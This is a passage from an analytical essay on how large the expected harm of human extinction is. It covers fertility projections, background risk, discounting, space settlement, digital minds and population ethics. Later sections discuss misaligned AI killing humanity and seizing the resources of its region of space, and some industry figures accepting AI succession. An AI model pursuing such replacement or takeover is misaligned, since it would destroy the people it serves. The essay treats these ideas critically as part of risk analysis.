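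*Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) extends an earlier UN projection beyond 2100. It assumes that every country's fertility then moves gradually toward the same long-run level, with life expectancy rising to 100. One scenario sets that level at 1.66 children per woman, the US rate in 2020. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and in this scenario only about 30 billion more ever will be.

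The total is so small because, at 1.66 children per woman, each generation is about four-fifths the size of the last. A series that shrinks by a fifth at every step adds up to five times its first term. About 4 billion people are born in 30 years at today's rate, so the series comes to roughly 20 billion. Higher birth rates before 2100 bring the total closer to 30 billion.

Other low fertility rates change the timing of the decline more than the general result. If the world converges to 1.2 children per woman, as in East Asia today, the population falls below 1 billion in 2340 and halves again by 2380. At 1.5, like Europe's rate, it reaches those levels 60 and 90 years later. Even at 1.8, the total number of births, past and future, stays below about 150 billion.

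In the running case, the expected harm is 30,000 lives if we assume 30 billion later births, and 100 million lives if we assume 10¹⁴. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 3,000 even before any ethical questions are considered.

There is good evidence that low fertility will last for some time. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, looked at how many children women have over their lifetimes, which matters more for long-run population than births in a single year. Where this number has fallen low, it hasn't recovered. Pronatal policies can greatly affect births in a given year without changing the lifetime total much. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports a new analysis by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think global fertility has probably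 already fallen below the replacement rate. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, about 30 years earlier than the UN projects.

Thorstad considers two ways the decline might reverse. Groups that have many children could make up a growing share of the population, or technology could make raising children easier. He replies that fertility is falling quickly even in the most fertile groups, and that children don't reliably copy their parents' family size. He adds that birth rates fell even as washing machines and disposable diapers arrived, incomes rose and working hours got shorter.

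These are strong reasons not to expect a recovery soon, but much weaker reasons to think that fertility will stay below replacement until nobody is left, which the figure of 30 billion requires. Spears and colleagues present their results as the consequences of assumed birth rates, and they warn that their method wasn't designed to predict what happens when the population becomes very small. They also model recoveries. If fertility starts rising to replacement in 2125, the population eventually settles at about 8 billion. If the rise starts in 2175, the population settles between 2 and 4 billion, depending on how low fertility has fallen by then.

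Since M is an average over possible futures, even an unlikely recovery has a large effect on it. Give a 10 percent chance to a population of 3 billion that lasts for Newberry's 10,000 centuries:

0.1 × 3 × 10⁹ × 10⁴ = 3 × 10¹² lives.

That is a hundred times the 30 billion. Anyone who uses 30 billion is therefore claiming either that recovery is almost impossible or that humanity won't last long even if it recovers. *With a Whimper* (Spears and Geruso, 2023) gives one reason to take the second claim seriously. A small population may be unable to survive a threat that a larger one could, so depopulation could shorten humanity's future as well as reduce the number of people in each generation.

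### Risk in one century and risk over all of them

Low fertility reduces the number of lives per century. Thorstad's other corrections concern the number of centuries, and he begins by separating the risk in one period from the cumulative risk over many. If the chance of extinction is r in every century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)^N, and the cumulative risk is

1 − (1 − r)^N.

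A risk of 1 percent per century may sound mild, but over 100 centuries it amounts to a 63 percent chance of extinction.

Thorstad uses the distinction to reinterpret a famous claim of Bostrom's. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, since

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸.

This is right if the 10⁻⁸ is an extra chance of surviving the entire billion years. But for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving ten million centuries, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. On their estimates, Bostrom's apparently tiny improvement would require cutting the risk per century by a factor of about 100,000 and keeping it there.

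However, a low chance of reaching the end doesn't by itself make the future small, because M depends on how long humanity would last on average. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001 percent risk per thousand years, which leaves a 0.0045 percent chance of lasting a billion years. With that constant risk and no end date, humanity would last 100 million years on average.

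The researcher in the running case adds one in a million to the risk of extinction in the near future. Without that addition, humanity would be slightly more likely to survive this period, but it would still face later dangers. So the right multiplier is the average number of lives that would follow, given those dangers.

### Putting background risk into the sum

Let v be the number of lives in each century that humanity survives. The chance of getting through the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected number of later lives is

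M = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … + (1 − r)^N] = v × Σ (1 − r)^i, for i from 1 to N.

When N is much larger than 1/r, the terms near the end are negligible and the sum is very close to (1 − r)/r. With v = 10¹⁰ lives per century and a risk of 20 percent,

10¹⁰ × 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 × 10¹⁰ lives.

With a risk of 1 percent,

10¹⁰ × 0.99 / 0.01 ≈ 10¹² lives.

With no risk at all for 10,000 centuries, every term equals 1 and the total is 10¹⁴. The researcher's expected harm is therefore about 40,000 lives, 1 million lives or 100 million lives, depending on the danger that humanity would otherwise have gone on to face. (Hazem's estimate in the first section used the same sum, with generations instead of centuries.)

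The two results that include risk no longer depend on N. At a risk of 20 percent per century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, whether the Earth stays habitable for a million years or a billion. Bostrom's scenario gives fewer lives than Newberry's because he assumed a smaller population. At the same risk, his 10¹⁶ lives fall to 4 × 10⁹, about half the number of people alive today.

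The danger in later centuries affects the product Δp × M because it helps determine M, but the present level of danger doesn't affect the product. Thorstad concludes that someone who thinks the risk is high and will stay high should see less at stake in preventing any particular catastrophe, since another one will probably follow. He suggests that many people who argue over the level of risk have been helping their opponents.

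Thorstad also shows how much the corrections can change an estimate. In 2017 the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated how cost-effective it would be to spend $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by one hundredth of its level. They assumed 10 billion people for a million years. If the original risk is 2 percent per century, their method gives a cost of 12.5 cents per life-year saved. With an extinction risk of 20 percent per century from all causes, Thorstad gets about $50. If the spending reduces biological risk only in the present century, the cost is $250, compared with about $100 for the best global health programs.

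A researcher might publish a dangerous method that stays available permanently, which would raise the risk of extinction in every later century. If r is the risk per century, the expected harm is then about 1/r times as large as for a single addition now, which is what the running case describes. That is five times as large at 20 percent per century and a hundred times as large at 1 percent.

Background risk and low fertility don't reduce M independently. A background risk of 1 percent cuts Newberry's total by a factor of a hundred, but it hardly changes the low-fertility scenario's total of 30 billion people, because most of them would be born within about three centuries.

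### The time of perils

A constant r is a strong assumption. Humanity might be going through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk falls to a very low level and stays there. This is the *time of perils* hypothesis, which Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* traces to Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit. Anyone who believes both that extinction is fairly likely this century and that an enormous number of lives depends on avoiding it needs something like this hypothesis.

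Suppose the risk is r₁ for the next k centuries and r₂ in every century after that. The expected number of centuries is then

[(1 − r₁) + … + (1 − r₁)^k] + (1 − r₁)^k × (1 − r₂)/r₂.

The term after the brackets is the chance of surviving the dangerous period multiplied by the average number of centuries that follow. The table uses 10¹⁰ lives per century and r₁ = 20 percent. A later risk of 0.01 percent per century corresponds to Newberry's figure of a million years for humanity's expected lifespan.

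| Length of the dangerous period | Risk per century afterwards | Expected centuries | Expected harm in the running case |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never ends | 20% | 4 | 40,000 lives |
| 2 centuries | 1% | 65 | 650,000 lives |
| 2 centuries | 0.01% | 6,400 | 64 million lives |
| 10 centuries | 0.01% | 1,080 | 11 million lives |
| 50 centuries | 0.01% | 4.1 | 41,000 lives |

For M to stay near 10¹⁴, the dangerous period must be short and the later risk must be extremely low. A forum *Summary* of a related paper by Thorstad describes the hypothesis as fewer than 50 centuries of high risk followed by less than 1 percent per century. Those limits are too loose if the present risk is 20 percent per century. Humanity would have almost no chance of surviving 50 such centuries, and a later risk of just under 1 percent would still remove 99 percent of Newberry's total.

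The risk must also fall for every kind of catastrophe. If humanity solved the problem of dangerous AI but still faced a 5 percent risk per century from engineered diseases, it would last only about 20 more centuries on average. The philosopher Carl Shulman, quoted in EA Forum's *Time of perils*, thinks it quite likely that the total rate will approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. One of his reasons is that wealth and technology will make people immune to natural disasters. That is plausible, but natural disasters account for very little of the present danger, and the technologies that protect people from asteroids don't protect them from catastrophes that people cause.

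Thorstad's own doubts are partly political. Each generation would have to make sacrifices to keep the risk low, although almost all of the benefit would go to people born later. No generation can punish its successors for being careless, and even a few careless ones could undo much of the benefit.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that this picture doesn't fit AI. Humanity faces the danger of an asteroid strike every century, but superintelligence may be dangerous only once. If nobody can ever build it, or if people build it and survive its arrival, it won't kill them later. The danger from AI would then fall without hundreds of generations having to cooperate. The reply also suggests that a benign superintelligence with no rivals might remove the other risks, though it accepts Thorstad's point that removing only some risks, or suppressing all of them for a while,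 would not be enough.

The single-trial argument is a good objection to using the same r for AI in every century. It is less convincing as a forecast, because developers may keep building more capable systems, and each could be a new trial. A superintelligent protector would solve the political problem, but only by giving one system lasting control over every source of danger. In the running case, the same technology is then both the threat and the reason to expect a long future if people survive it.

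An estimator can weight the hypothesis by its probability without deciding whether it is true. The table's figure is 64 million lives if two dangerous centuries are followed by very low risk, compared with 40,000 if the danger never ends. A 1 in 1,600 chance that the hypothesis is true adds another 40,000 lives, which doubles the expected harm. At a 10 percent chance, the total is about 6.4 million.

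Defenders of a low M can answer that a probability of 10 percent needs support. The hypothesis requires risk to fall more than a thousandfold and stay that low for a million years, and nobody has seen anything similar. But to keep the estimate near 40,000, they need to be confident that the probability is well below one in a thousand, which is also hard to justify because the distant future is so uncertain.

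### Discounting later lives

Some people accept that billions of later lives might exist but give each life less weight the later it comes. They use the same pure time preference that Bostrom applied to years of life, but apply it to whole lives. Unlike the single weight w in the first section, this weight shrinks with each year further into the future. It is not based on the usual reason for discounting money, which is that people expect to be richer later and will need an extra dollar less.

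With B births a year and a discount rate of d a year, the discounted total is

B/(1 + d) + B/(1 + d)² + B/(1 + d)³ + … = B/d.

For 130 million births a year and a rate of 1 percent,

130 million / 0.01 = 13 billion.

The total never exceeds 13 billion, however long humanity lasts. The researcher's expected harm from lost future births is 13,000 lives, which is the same order of magnitude as the 8,000 expected deaths among people alive now. The total falls to 2.6 billion at a rate of 5 percent and rises to 130 billion at 0.1 percent.

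Discounting therefore affects the sum in much the same way as background risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show that the two are equivalent in a simple economic model. If a family line keeps a constant size and its members care about all its generations equally, they discount the future at exactly the annual rate of extinction risk. People who learn that extinction is more likely then become less willing to invest in the future, including in measures that would prevent extinction. The model gives a reason to discount *possible* lives for the chance that they never happen. Including r in the sum already does this, so an estimator who also raises d for the same reason counts the danger twice.

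A pure discount rate needs some other justification, and one possibility is how people behave. Growiec and Prettner cite an analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by an average of about 33 percent a year, while economists who model whole economies typically use about 5 percent. These rates come mostly from decisions about people's own money, consumption or health. Someone who would rather have $100 today than $130 next year hasn't expressed a view on whether a death next year matters less than a death today.

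Economists have also worried that without discounting, the present generation would have to give up almost everything for the vast number of people to come. That would be a serious problem for a theory of how much to save or donate. It matters less here because the question is how much harm a researcher risks causing, and people generally accept a stricter duty not to endanger others than to make sacrifices for them.

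The main argument against discounting is that a person's date of birth seems irrelevant to how much their life matters. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, one life today counts as much as about 21,000 lives a thousand years from now. Few people now would agree with a ruler in the year 1026 who used that rate and so treated the death of all 8 billion people alive today as no worse than about 380,000 deaths in his own time.

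Defenders of discounting can reply that it is acceptable to care more about those close to us. Parents put their own children ahead of strangers, and perhaps a generation may put itself and its children ahead of people in the distant future. This is probably the best argument for giving later lives less weight, but it doesn't support a constant discount rate. People born 500 years from now and those born 600 years from now are about equally strangers to anyone alive today, yet a rate of 1 percent a year gives each person in the earlier group 2.7 times as much weight.

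If the weight of a later life depends on closeness, it should fall over the first few generations and then level off. If it never drops below a thousandth of the weight of a present life, Newberry's 10¹⁴ later lives count for at least 10¹¹ present lives, and the researcher's expected harm is at least 100,000 lives. M stays near the size of the present population only if the weight keeps falling toward zero for as long as people exist.

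## Counting the lives that space settlement might allow

The totals for lost future generations assume that people stay on Earth, where life runs on about one two-billionth of the Sun's power. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion other stars, and billions of other galaxies may be within reach. Writers who estimate *cosmic potential* ask how many people could live on all that energy. Their basic formula is

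lives = stars reached × people supported by each star × centuries,

which assumes, as before, that a life lasts about 100 years. The people may be biological or digital. A digital person is a mind that runs on a computer and has experiences that matter morally. For digital people, the number per star is the energy or computing power that the star can supply, divided by what one mind needs.

### Bostrom's 10³⁵ and 10⁵⁸

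In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom asked what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and has roughly 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people lived around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay would mean the loss of about 30 trillion possible lives.

Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe matters more than settling space quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose at most about 1 percent of the total. By his estimate, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

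His book *Superintelligence* (2014) extends the count to every star that probes from Earth could ever reach. That number is finite because the expansion of the universe is accelerating and carries distant galaxies out of range. Probes traveling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars, and at 99 percent of the speed of light about 2 × 10²⁰. (Pablo (2022), in a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, rounds the range to between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰.) Bostrom supposes that a tenth of the stars have a habitable planet, and that each planet supports a billion people for a billion years:

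2 × 10²⁰ × 0.1 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 2 × 10³⁵ biological lives.

For digital lives he counts computer operations. He imagines solar collectors around each star that power 10⁴⁷ operations per second for 10¹⁸ seconds, or about 30 billion years:

10²⁰ × 10⁴⁷ × 10¹⁸ = 10⁸⁵ operations.

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the same total. Simulating one human brain might take 10¹⁸ operations per second, so a 100-year life would take roughly 10²⁷ operations, and 10⁸⁵ operations would be enough for 10⁵⁸ lives. In the running case, the researcher's expected harm is about 10²⁹ lives with the biological total and 10⁵² with the digital one.

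The number of digital people per star is especially uncertain. Bostrom's inputs imply 10²⁹ at a time. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* assumes 10⁴² operations per second from each star and 10¹⁶ for each mind, which makes 10²⁶. Newberry gives digital people 1 percent of the Sun's output and assumes that each needs 20 watts, like a human brain, which makes about 5 × 10²², or a two-millionth of Bostrom's figure for the same kind of star. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic point out that computing takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a civilization that saved its energy until the universe had cooled could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing with it.

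### From what could exist to what we should expect

Bostrom's totals are numbers of people who *could* exist if humanity settled the whole reachable universe. Newberry instead estimates the expected number of people by calculating a total for each stage of expansion and weighting it by that stage's probability.

Newberry's Solar System total starts from the 11 billion people assumed for Earth. The Sun's whole output is about two billion times the power that sustains life here, so it could support about 2 × 10¹⁹ people. Newberry assumes that a civilization on this scale is equally likely to last for any period between one million and five billion years, so the average is 2.5 billion:

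2 × 10¹⁹ × 2.5 × 10⁷ centuries = 5 × 10²⁶, or roughly 10²⁷ lives.

For the Milky Way, the upper limit on duration is ten trillion years, after which very few new stars will form. Newberry halves the average duration from 5 trillion years to 2.5 trillion, to allow for the possibility that the vacuum of space is unstable and will collapse, killing everyone. For the reachable universe, Newberry multiplies the Milky Way figure by about four billion, the number of galaxies within reach.

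The table gives Newberry's published totals. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and the last column multiplies them by the biological totals.

| Largest region settled | Biological lives | Lives with digital people | Illustrative probability | Contribution to M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 90% | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ | 9% | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ | 0.9% | 9 × 10³³ |
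| Reachable universe | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ | 0.1% | 10⁴² |

M is about 10⁴², and essentially all of it comes from the scenario with a 0.1 percent chance. Doubling that probability would double M, but doubling the chance of settling the Solar System would not noticeably change it. If the probability in the fourth row is a guess, then M is also a guess, even if the first three rows are carefully argued.

Newberry's own average of 10³⁰ lives is hard to reconcile with these totals. Even without digital people, a one-in-a-million chance of settling the Milky Way would be enough to produce that average. For the average to be that low, the chance of settling the reachable universe could be no more than 10⁻¹⁵. But Newberry argues that it would be overconfident to believe humanity will never expand beyond the Solar System, and anyone who gives that argument even modest weight should get an average far above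 10³⁰.

### Checking the published arithmetic

The pessimistic total of 10²⁸ quoted earlier is Newberry's result for "an extremely conservative reader." This reader thinks humanity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further. The reader also expects digital people to get a trillionth of future resources and to use them a billion times as efficiently as biological people do. The calculation has three parts:

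- Earth contributes 10¹⁴ lives.
- The Solar System contributes 10⁻⁴ × 10²⁷ = 10²³ lives.
- Digital people multiply the total by 1 + 10⁻¹² × 10⁹ = 1.001.

The answer is 10²³, so the published figure of 10²⁸ is 100,000 times too high. Rounding can't explain the gap, because this reader would expect only about 10²⁷ lives even if settlement of the Solar System were certain. Newberry ran the estimates through an online simulation, which may have used different inputs from the printed ones. With the printed inputs, the expected harm in the running case is 10¹⁷ lives, not the 10²² given in the earlier table.

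A second slip, in the opposite direction, understates the Milky Way's capacity. If each star supports 2 × 10¹⁹ people and the Milky Way has 10¹¹ stars, the galaxy supports 2 × 10³⁰ people, but Newberry prints 10²⁵. Correcting this raises the biological total for the Milky Way from 10³⁶ to about 5 × 10⁴⁰, and the total for the reachable universe from 10⁴⁵ to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The correction also undermines the assumption that digital people are a billion times as efficient as biological people. That ratio matches Newberry's printed capacities for the Milky Way, but the Solar System figures imply a ratio of only about 5,000.

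Neither error undermines Newberry's main claim that the expected future is vast. Readers would notice if someone overstated the world's population by a factor of 100,000, but they have no intuition for whether the number of future lives should be 10²³ or 10²⁸, so they can find such a mistake only by redoing the multiplication. Quoting the total with its inputs is therefore safer than quoting a power of ten alone.

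### Whether anyone will settle the stars

There is a fairly good case that space settlement is physically possible. *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes an earlier design in which a civilization uses a small fraction of one solar system to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy. The probes then copy themselves again to settle each galaxy's stars. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) accepts this case and considers what the probes would do on arrival and how they could send anything back. It calls its own engineering extremely speculative.

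Even if a design for space settlement is workable, people may never carry it out, or the settlers may have little left to live on. *Space races* discusses the economist Robin Hanson's worry that competition would push settlers to spend a growing share of the resources they find on reaching the next place first. Speed also matters, since probes could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light and about 4 billion at 99 percent.

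Humanity would also have to survive until settlement began. With a background risk of 20 percent per century, the chance of lasting ten centuries is about 11 percent, which cuts M by a factor of nine. That reduction is small compared with the factor of 10³¹ between Newberry's totals for Earth and the reachable universe. Doubts about settlement alone would bring M back down to 10¹⁴ only if the probability of intergalactic expansion were around 10⁻³¹ or lower. It is hard to see what evidence could justify such confidence that expansion won't happen, though some decision theorists would say that decisions shouldn't depend on probabilities that small.

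### Whether digital minds count

Newberry argues that digital people could exist, citing surveys in which most experts expected AI to match human workers eventually. Those surveys concern what machines can do, so they leave open whether the machines would feel anything. Newberry accepts that digital people are less likely than AI with human-level abilities, but thinks the possibility is too serious to ignore.

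If there is a 10 percent chance that digital minds have experiences that matter, the digital part of M falls by a factor of ten, from 10⁵⁴ to 10⁵³ in the largest scenario. It would equal the biological total only if the chance were about one in a billion. So someone who is merely doubtful about machine consciousness still gets an M made up almost entirely of digital lives.

Lives are also hard to count when minds are digital. Unlike a human, a digital mind might run for millions of years, merge with others or exist in a thousand identical copies, and nobody has an agreed way to say how many lives that makes. Bostrom avoids the problem by imagining simulated humans who each live for 100 years, but a civilization of digital minds would have little reason to organize itself that way.

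### Whether someone else would use the same stars

Extinction destroys the whole cosmic potential only if nobody else would have made good use of it. Let C be the value of what humanity would have done with the resources, and let s be the average value of what happens to them after human extinction, as a fraction of C. Then

M = 8 × 10⁹ + (1 − s) × C.

If aliens would otherwise settle the same galaxies and live equally good lives there, s is close to 1 and the loss is mostly of people on Earth. Hanson has argued that fast-expanding civilizations may be common. If so, humanity's share of the reachable stars could also be much smaller than Bostrom assumed. Another intelligent species might even evolve on Earth.

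No one has seen an alien civilization, so s could be almost anything here. But even a 90 percent chance that an equally good civilization would replace humanity reduces M by only a factor of ten. The possibility of aliens can also count against human expansion, since humans might conquer, exploit or exterminate them.

### Whether the future would be good

Counting lives as a loss assumes that they would have been worth living. Suppose that N people will live if humanity survives. There is a probability g that their lives are good, with an average value of 1, and a probability b that they are bad, with an average value of −k. Then

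M = N × (g − k × b).

If N = 10³⁶, g = 60 percent and b = 20 percent, M is 4 × 10³⁵ when bad lives are as bad as good lives are good (k = 1), but −2 × 10³⁵ when they are four times as bad (k = 4). In the second case, the researcher's added risk of extinction appears as an expected *benefit* worth 2 × 10²⁹ lives, and the 8,000 expected deaths are too few to affect the rounded total. Because N multiplies everything, a modest change of opinion about the quality of the future can change the estimate from one enormous number to another of the opposite sign.

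Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz have argued that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. A group of critics deliberately took the other side, pointing out that people might carry wild animals to other planets, and with them the hunger, disease and predation of nature. People might also build computer programs that suffer without anyone intending it or noticing. In the worst case, a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers didn't want) might run vast simulations full of suffering.

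One of these critics set out to make the strongest case for extinction but came to think that preventing it is probably good. He argued that the average depends on extreme futures, in which a powerful civilization or AI works hard to produce something. Some would work hard to produce happiness, but hardly anyone wants to produce misery for its own sake, and futures where nobody aims at either would contain much less of both. This argument is reasonable, but its last step is weak. Factory farming causes suffering on a huge scale even though no farmer wants animals to suffer, and a civilization spread over many galaxies could also cause suffering on that scale as a by-product.

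Another critic questioned whether happiness can make up for the worst suffering. He would not accept a week of the most terrible torture for any amount of happiness afterwards, and thinks a perfectly rational, self-interested person would refuse too. If he is right, M could be negative even when nearly everyone in the future is happy, because some people in a large enough population will probably suffer that much.

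The writer Holden Karnofsky gives a reason to doubt this. People accept a tiny risk of something terrible, such as a 1 in 100 million chance of dying young, for a modest benefit. If that is reasonable, then 100 million such benefits outweigh one such disaster. The critic replied that the example doesn't apply to torture, which is bad in itself, whereas an early death takes away something good. But people also accept small risks of agonizing injury when they drive to a restaurant, and it would be strange to call them all irrational. Karnofsky's argument seems stronger on this point, although a future with a great deal of torture could still be bad overall.

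People who expect a mixed future can also argue for keeping options open, because extinction is permanent, while survivors who find that expansion is going badly could still change course. This adds to the harm of extinction only to the extent that the people or machines in charge would notice the suffering and care enough to stop.

### If AI outlives humanity

An AI that kills everyone may settle the galaxy itself, whereas an asteroid or a pandemic would leave no obvious successor. Bostrom's definition in *Existential Risk* covers the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life," which can include machines. So human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe under that definition if the AIs that replaced humanity lived well.

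In the formula above, s then stands for the value of the AIs' future compared with the future humanity would have had. The table uses C = 10³⁰ and the researcher's figure of one in a million.

| Value of the AI future (s) | M | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10³⁰ | 10²⁴ lives |
| 0.9 | 10²⁹ | 10²³ lives |
| 0.999 | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ lives |
| Exactly 1 | 8 × 10⁹ | 8,000 lives |
| 1.1 | −10²⁹ | A gain of 10²³ lives |

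The expected harm is 8,000 only if s equals 1 to about twenty decimal places. If an estimator thinks AI successors would be even slightly worse or better than human ones, the result is an astronomical loss or gain, respectively.

### Hendrycks's charge

The last row of the table worries Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. His *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, September 2026) charges that utilitarianism at AI companies endangers humanity. Utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the most well-being, no matter whose it is. According to Hendrycks, some of them picture a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Such AIs could be what the philosopher Robert Nozick called "utility monsters," beings who get so much more happiness from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian should give them everything.

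Some evidence suggests that influential people in AI would accept AI replacing humanity. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Google cofounder Larry Page called superintelligent AI the next step in evolution and dismissed efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction as "speciesist." Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a former Google DeepMind scientist, has said that "we should not resist succession." AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity (testimony on openparliament.ca).

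These remarks support only half of the charge, because Page and Sutton talked about evolution and neither quotation mentions adding up well-being across galaxies. Many people at the companies are also alarmed by the risk. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI labs signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. The letter doesn't show what the signers think about population ethics or what their employers will do, but it is hard to reconcile with general indifference to extinction.

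Readers of *Suicidal Compassion* raised several objections in the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. One was that a utilitarian can easily want humans to survive and stay in control, because AIs may have no well-being, be miserable, or fail to build a flourishing civilization. Another was that Hendrycks hadn't shown what is wrong with counting everyone's well-being equally. He had only drawn a conclusion from it that he and others dislike, and slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too.

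A third commenter argued that even someone who wants a universe of happy AIs needs to solve alignment first, since a misaligned AI would pursue some arbitrary goal and wouldn't try to make anyone happy. Someone else replied that an AI told to maximize its own well-being might succeed and kill everyone in the process. This is possible, but only if developers get the AI's concern for well-being right and its treatment of humans wrong.

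*Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about superintelligence, takes the third commenter's point further. It predicts that the outcome would horrify even people who value very different kinds of minds. Most possible AIs would not share that tolerance, and one that seized all the resources in its region of space could prevent any other civilization from existing there. If so, s is close to zero. More hopeful utilitarians reply that this argument relies on a stereotype of AIs with random, alien goals. They also say that killing everyone alive would be terrible, but not a loss on a cosmic scale.

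Perhaps the best reply to Hendrycks is that utilitarians don't have to choose between happy AIs and people. If Greenblatt is right that sparing humanity would take well under a billionth of AIs' eventual resources, a universe full of happy AIs has room for people as well. Bostrom's argument about delay also implies that utilitarians should wait, since spending a few thousand years making sure that the AIs are conscious and happy would lose almost none of the future's value. These are good reasons for a careful utilitarian to reject the gamble, but they don't fully answer Hendrycks, because the waiting is for the AIs' sake. A utilitarian who became confident that the AIs would flourish would have little reason left to insist on human survival if it ever required a lot of resources.

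The problem extends beyond utilitarians and AI companies. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong criticize three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI systems. They argue that the general principles in all three could put human interests far below those of animals or near-future AIs, and that the books understate this.

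Hendrycks (2026) argues for a different theory, Eigenism, under which an agent should weight each being's well-being by how closely that being is connected to the agent. Happy AIs in distant galaxies would then count for very little unless they shared a long history with humanity, and M would stay much closer to the number of people alive now.

The same weighting applies to people. The essay *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that, under the theory, each of us matters to ourselves 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger does. A commenter in the forum discussion noted that a table in the Eigenism paper gives a family dog about 75 percent of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. With weights like these, most of the 8,000 expected deaths in the running case would hardly count either.

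## What each theory of population ethics does to the multiplier

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Its theories disagree about how much of the harm of extinction lies in the lives that never begin. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a comparison that isolates this disagreement. It appears in the concluding section of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), as the wiki entry *Derek Parfit* notes.

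Parfit compared three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference is between peace and the 99 percent war. He thought it was between the two wars, because a few survivors could rebuild after the first, and only the second would end human history.

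With 8 billion people alive, the 99 percent war kills 7.92 billion. The larger war kills another 80 million and also destroys the future that the survivors' descendants would have had. If the survivors would have recovered fully, this additional loss is greater than the first, as Parfit claims, whenever that future is worth more than 7.84 billion present lives, which puts M above about 16 billion. Even the 30 billion later births in the low-fertility scenario are enough, provided that each counts as much as a life today.

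### Experiments on Parfit's comparison

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public a version of the question. They wrote "catastrophe" instead of "nuclear war" and lowered the death toll in the middle outcome to 80 percent, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Of 257 British participants who saw the plain version, 83 percent ranked the outcomes in the expected order. The researchers then asked those 213 people which difference was greater, and only 23 percent chose the difference between 80 percent and 100 percent deaths.

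Other participants saw altered versions. The table gives the share who thought the last step made the greater difference, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version of the question | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
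| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but if any survive, humanity eventually enjoys a very long and far happier future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and his coauthors conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term unless prompted to think about it. The results of the reminder in both countries support the claim about the long term. The claim about victims is less well supported, because the infertility version, which removes the deaths, made no statistically significant difference in the American sample.

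Among Oxford students, 37 percent chose the last step in the plain version and 77 percent in the version with the happy future. Among people who named existential risk as their most important cause, 24 of 28 chose it without any prompting. This is unsurprising, since they came from an effective altruism newsletter and similar groups.

Taken literally, the majority's answer sets a limit on M. An 80 percent catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people, and extinction kills the remaining 1.6 billion as well. Someone who thinks the first 6.4 billion deaths are a greater loss than everything extinction adds, and who expects survivors of the smaller catastrophe to recover, must value the lost future at less than 4.8 billion present lives. Adding the 8 billion people alive now puts M below 12.8 billion, and the researcher's expected harm in the running case below 12,800. But the share who disagreed with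 the majority doubled after a single reminder about the long term, so the limit reflects people's first reaction more than their settled view.

More recent surveys have used simpler questions. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 66 to 70 percent of American and Chinese participants thought extinction within the next century would be bad, 7 to 9 percent thought it would be good, and the rest said neither. These answers don't show how much of the badness people attribute to the lost future.

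### The total view

On the *total view*, an outcome is better the greater its sum of well-being, so every extra life worth living improves it. Let F be the number of later lives that extinction would prevent. If those lives would on average be as good as lives today, and a death now counts as the loss of one such life, then

M = 8 × 10⁹ + F.

With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ for F, the researcher's expected harm is 10 billion lives. All the large multipliers in the earlier sections rely on this view or a similar one.

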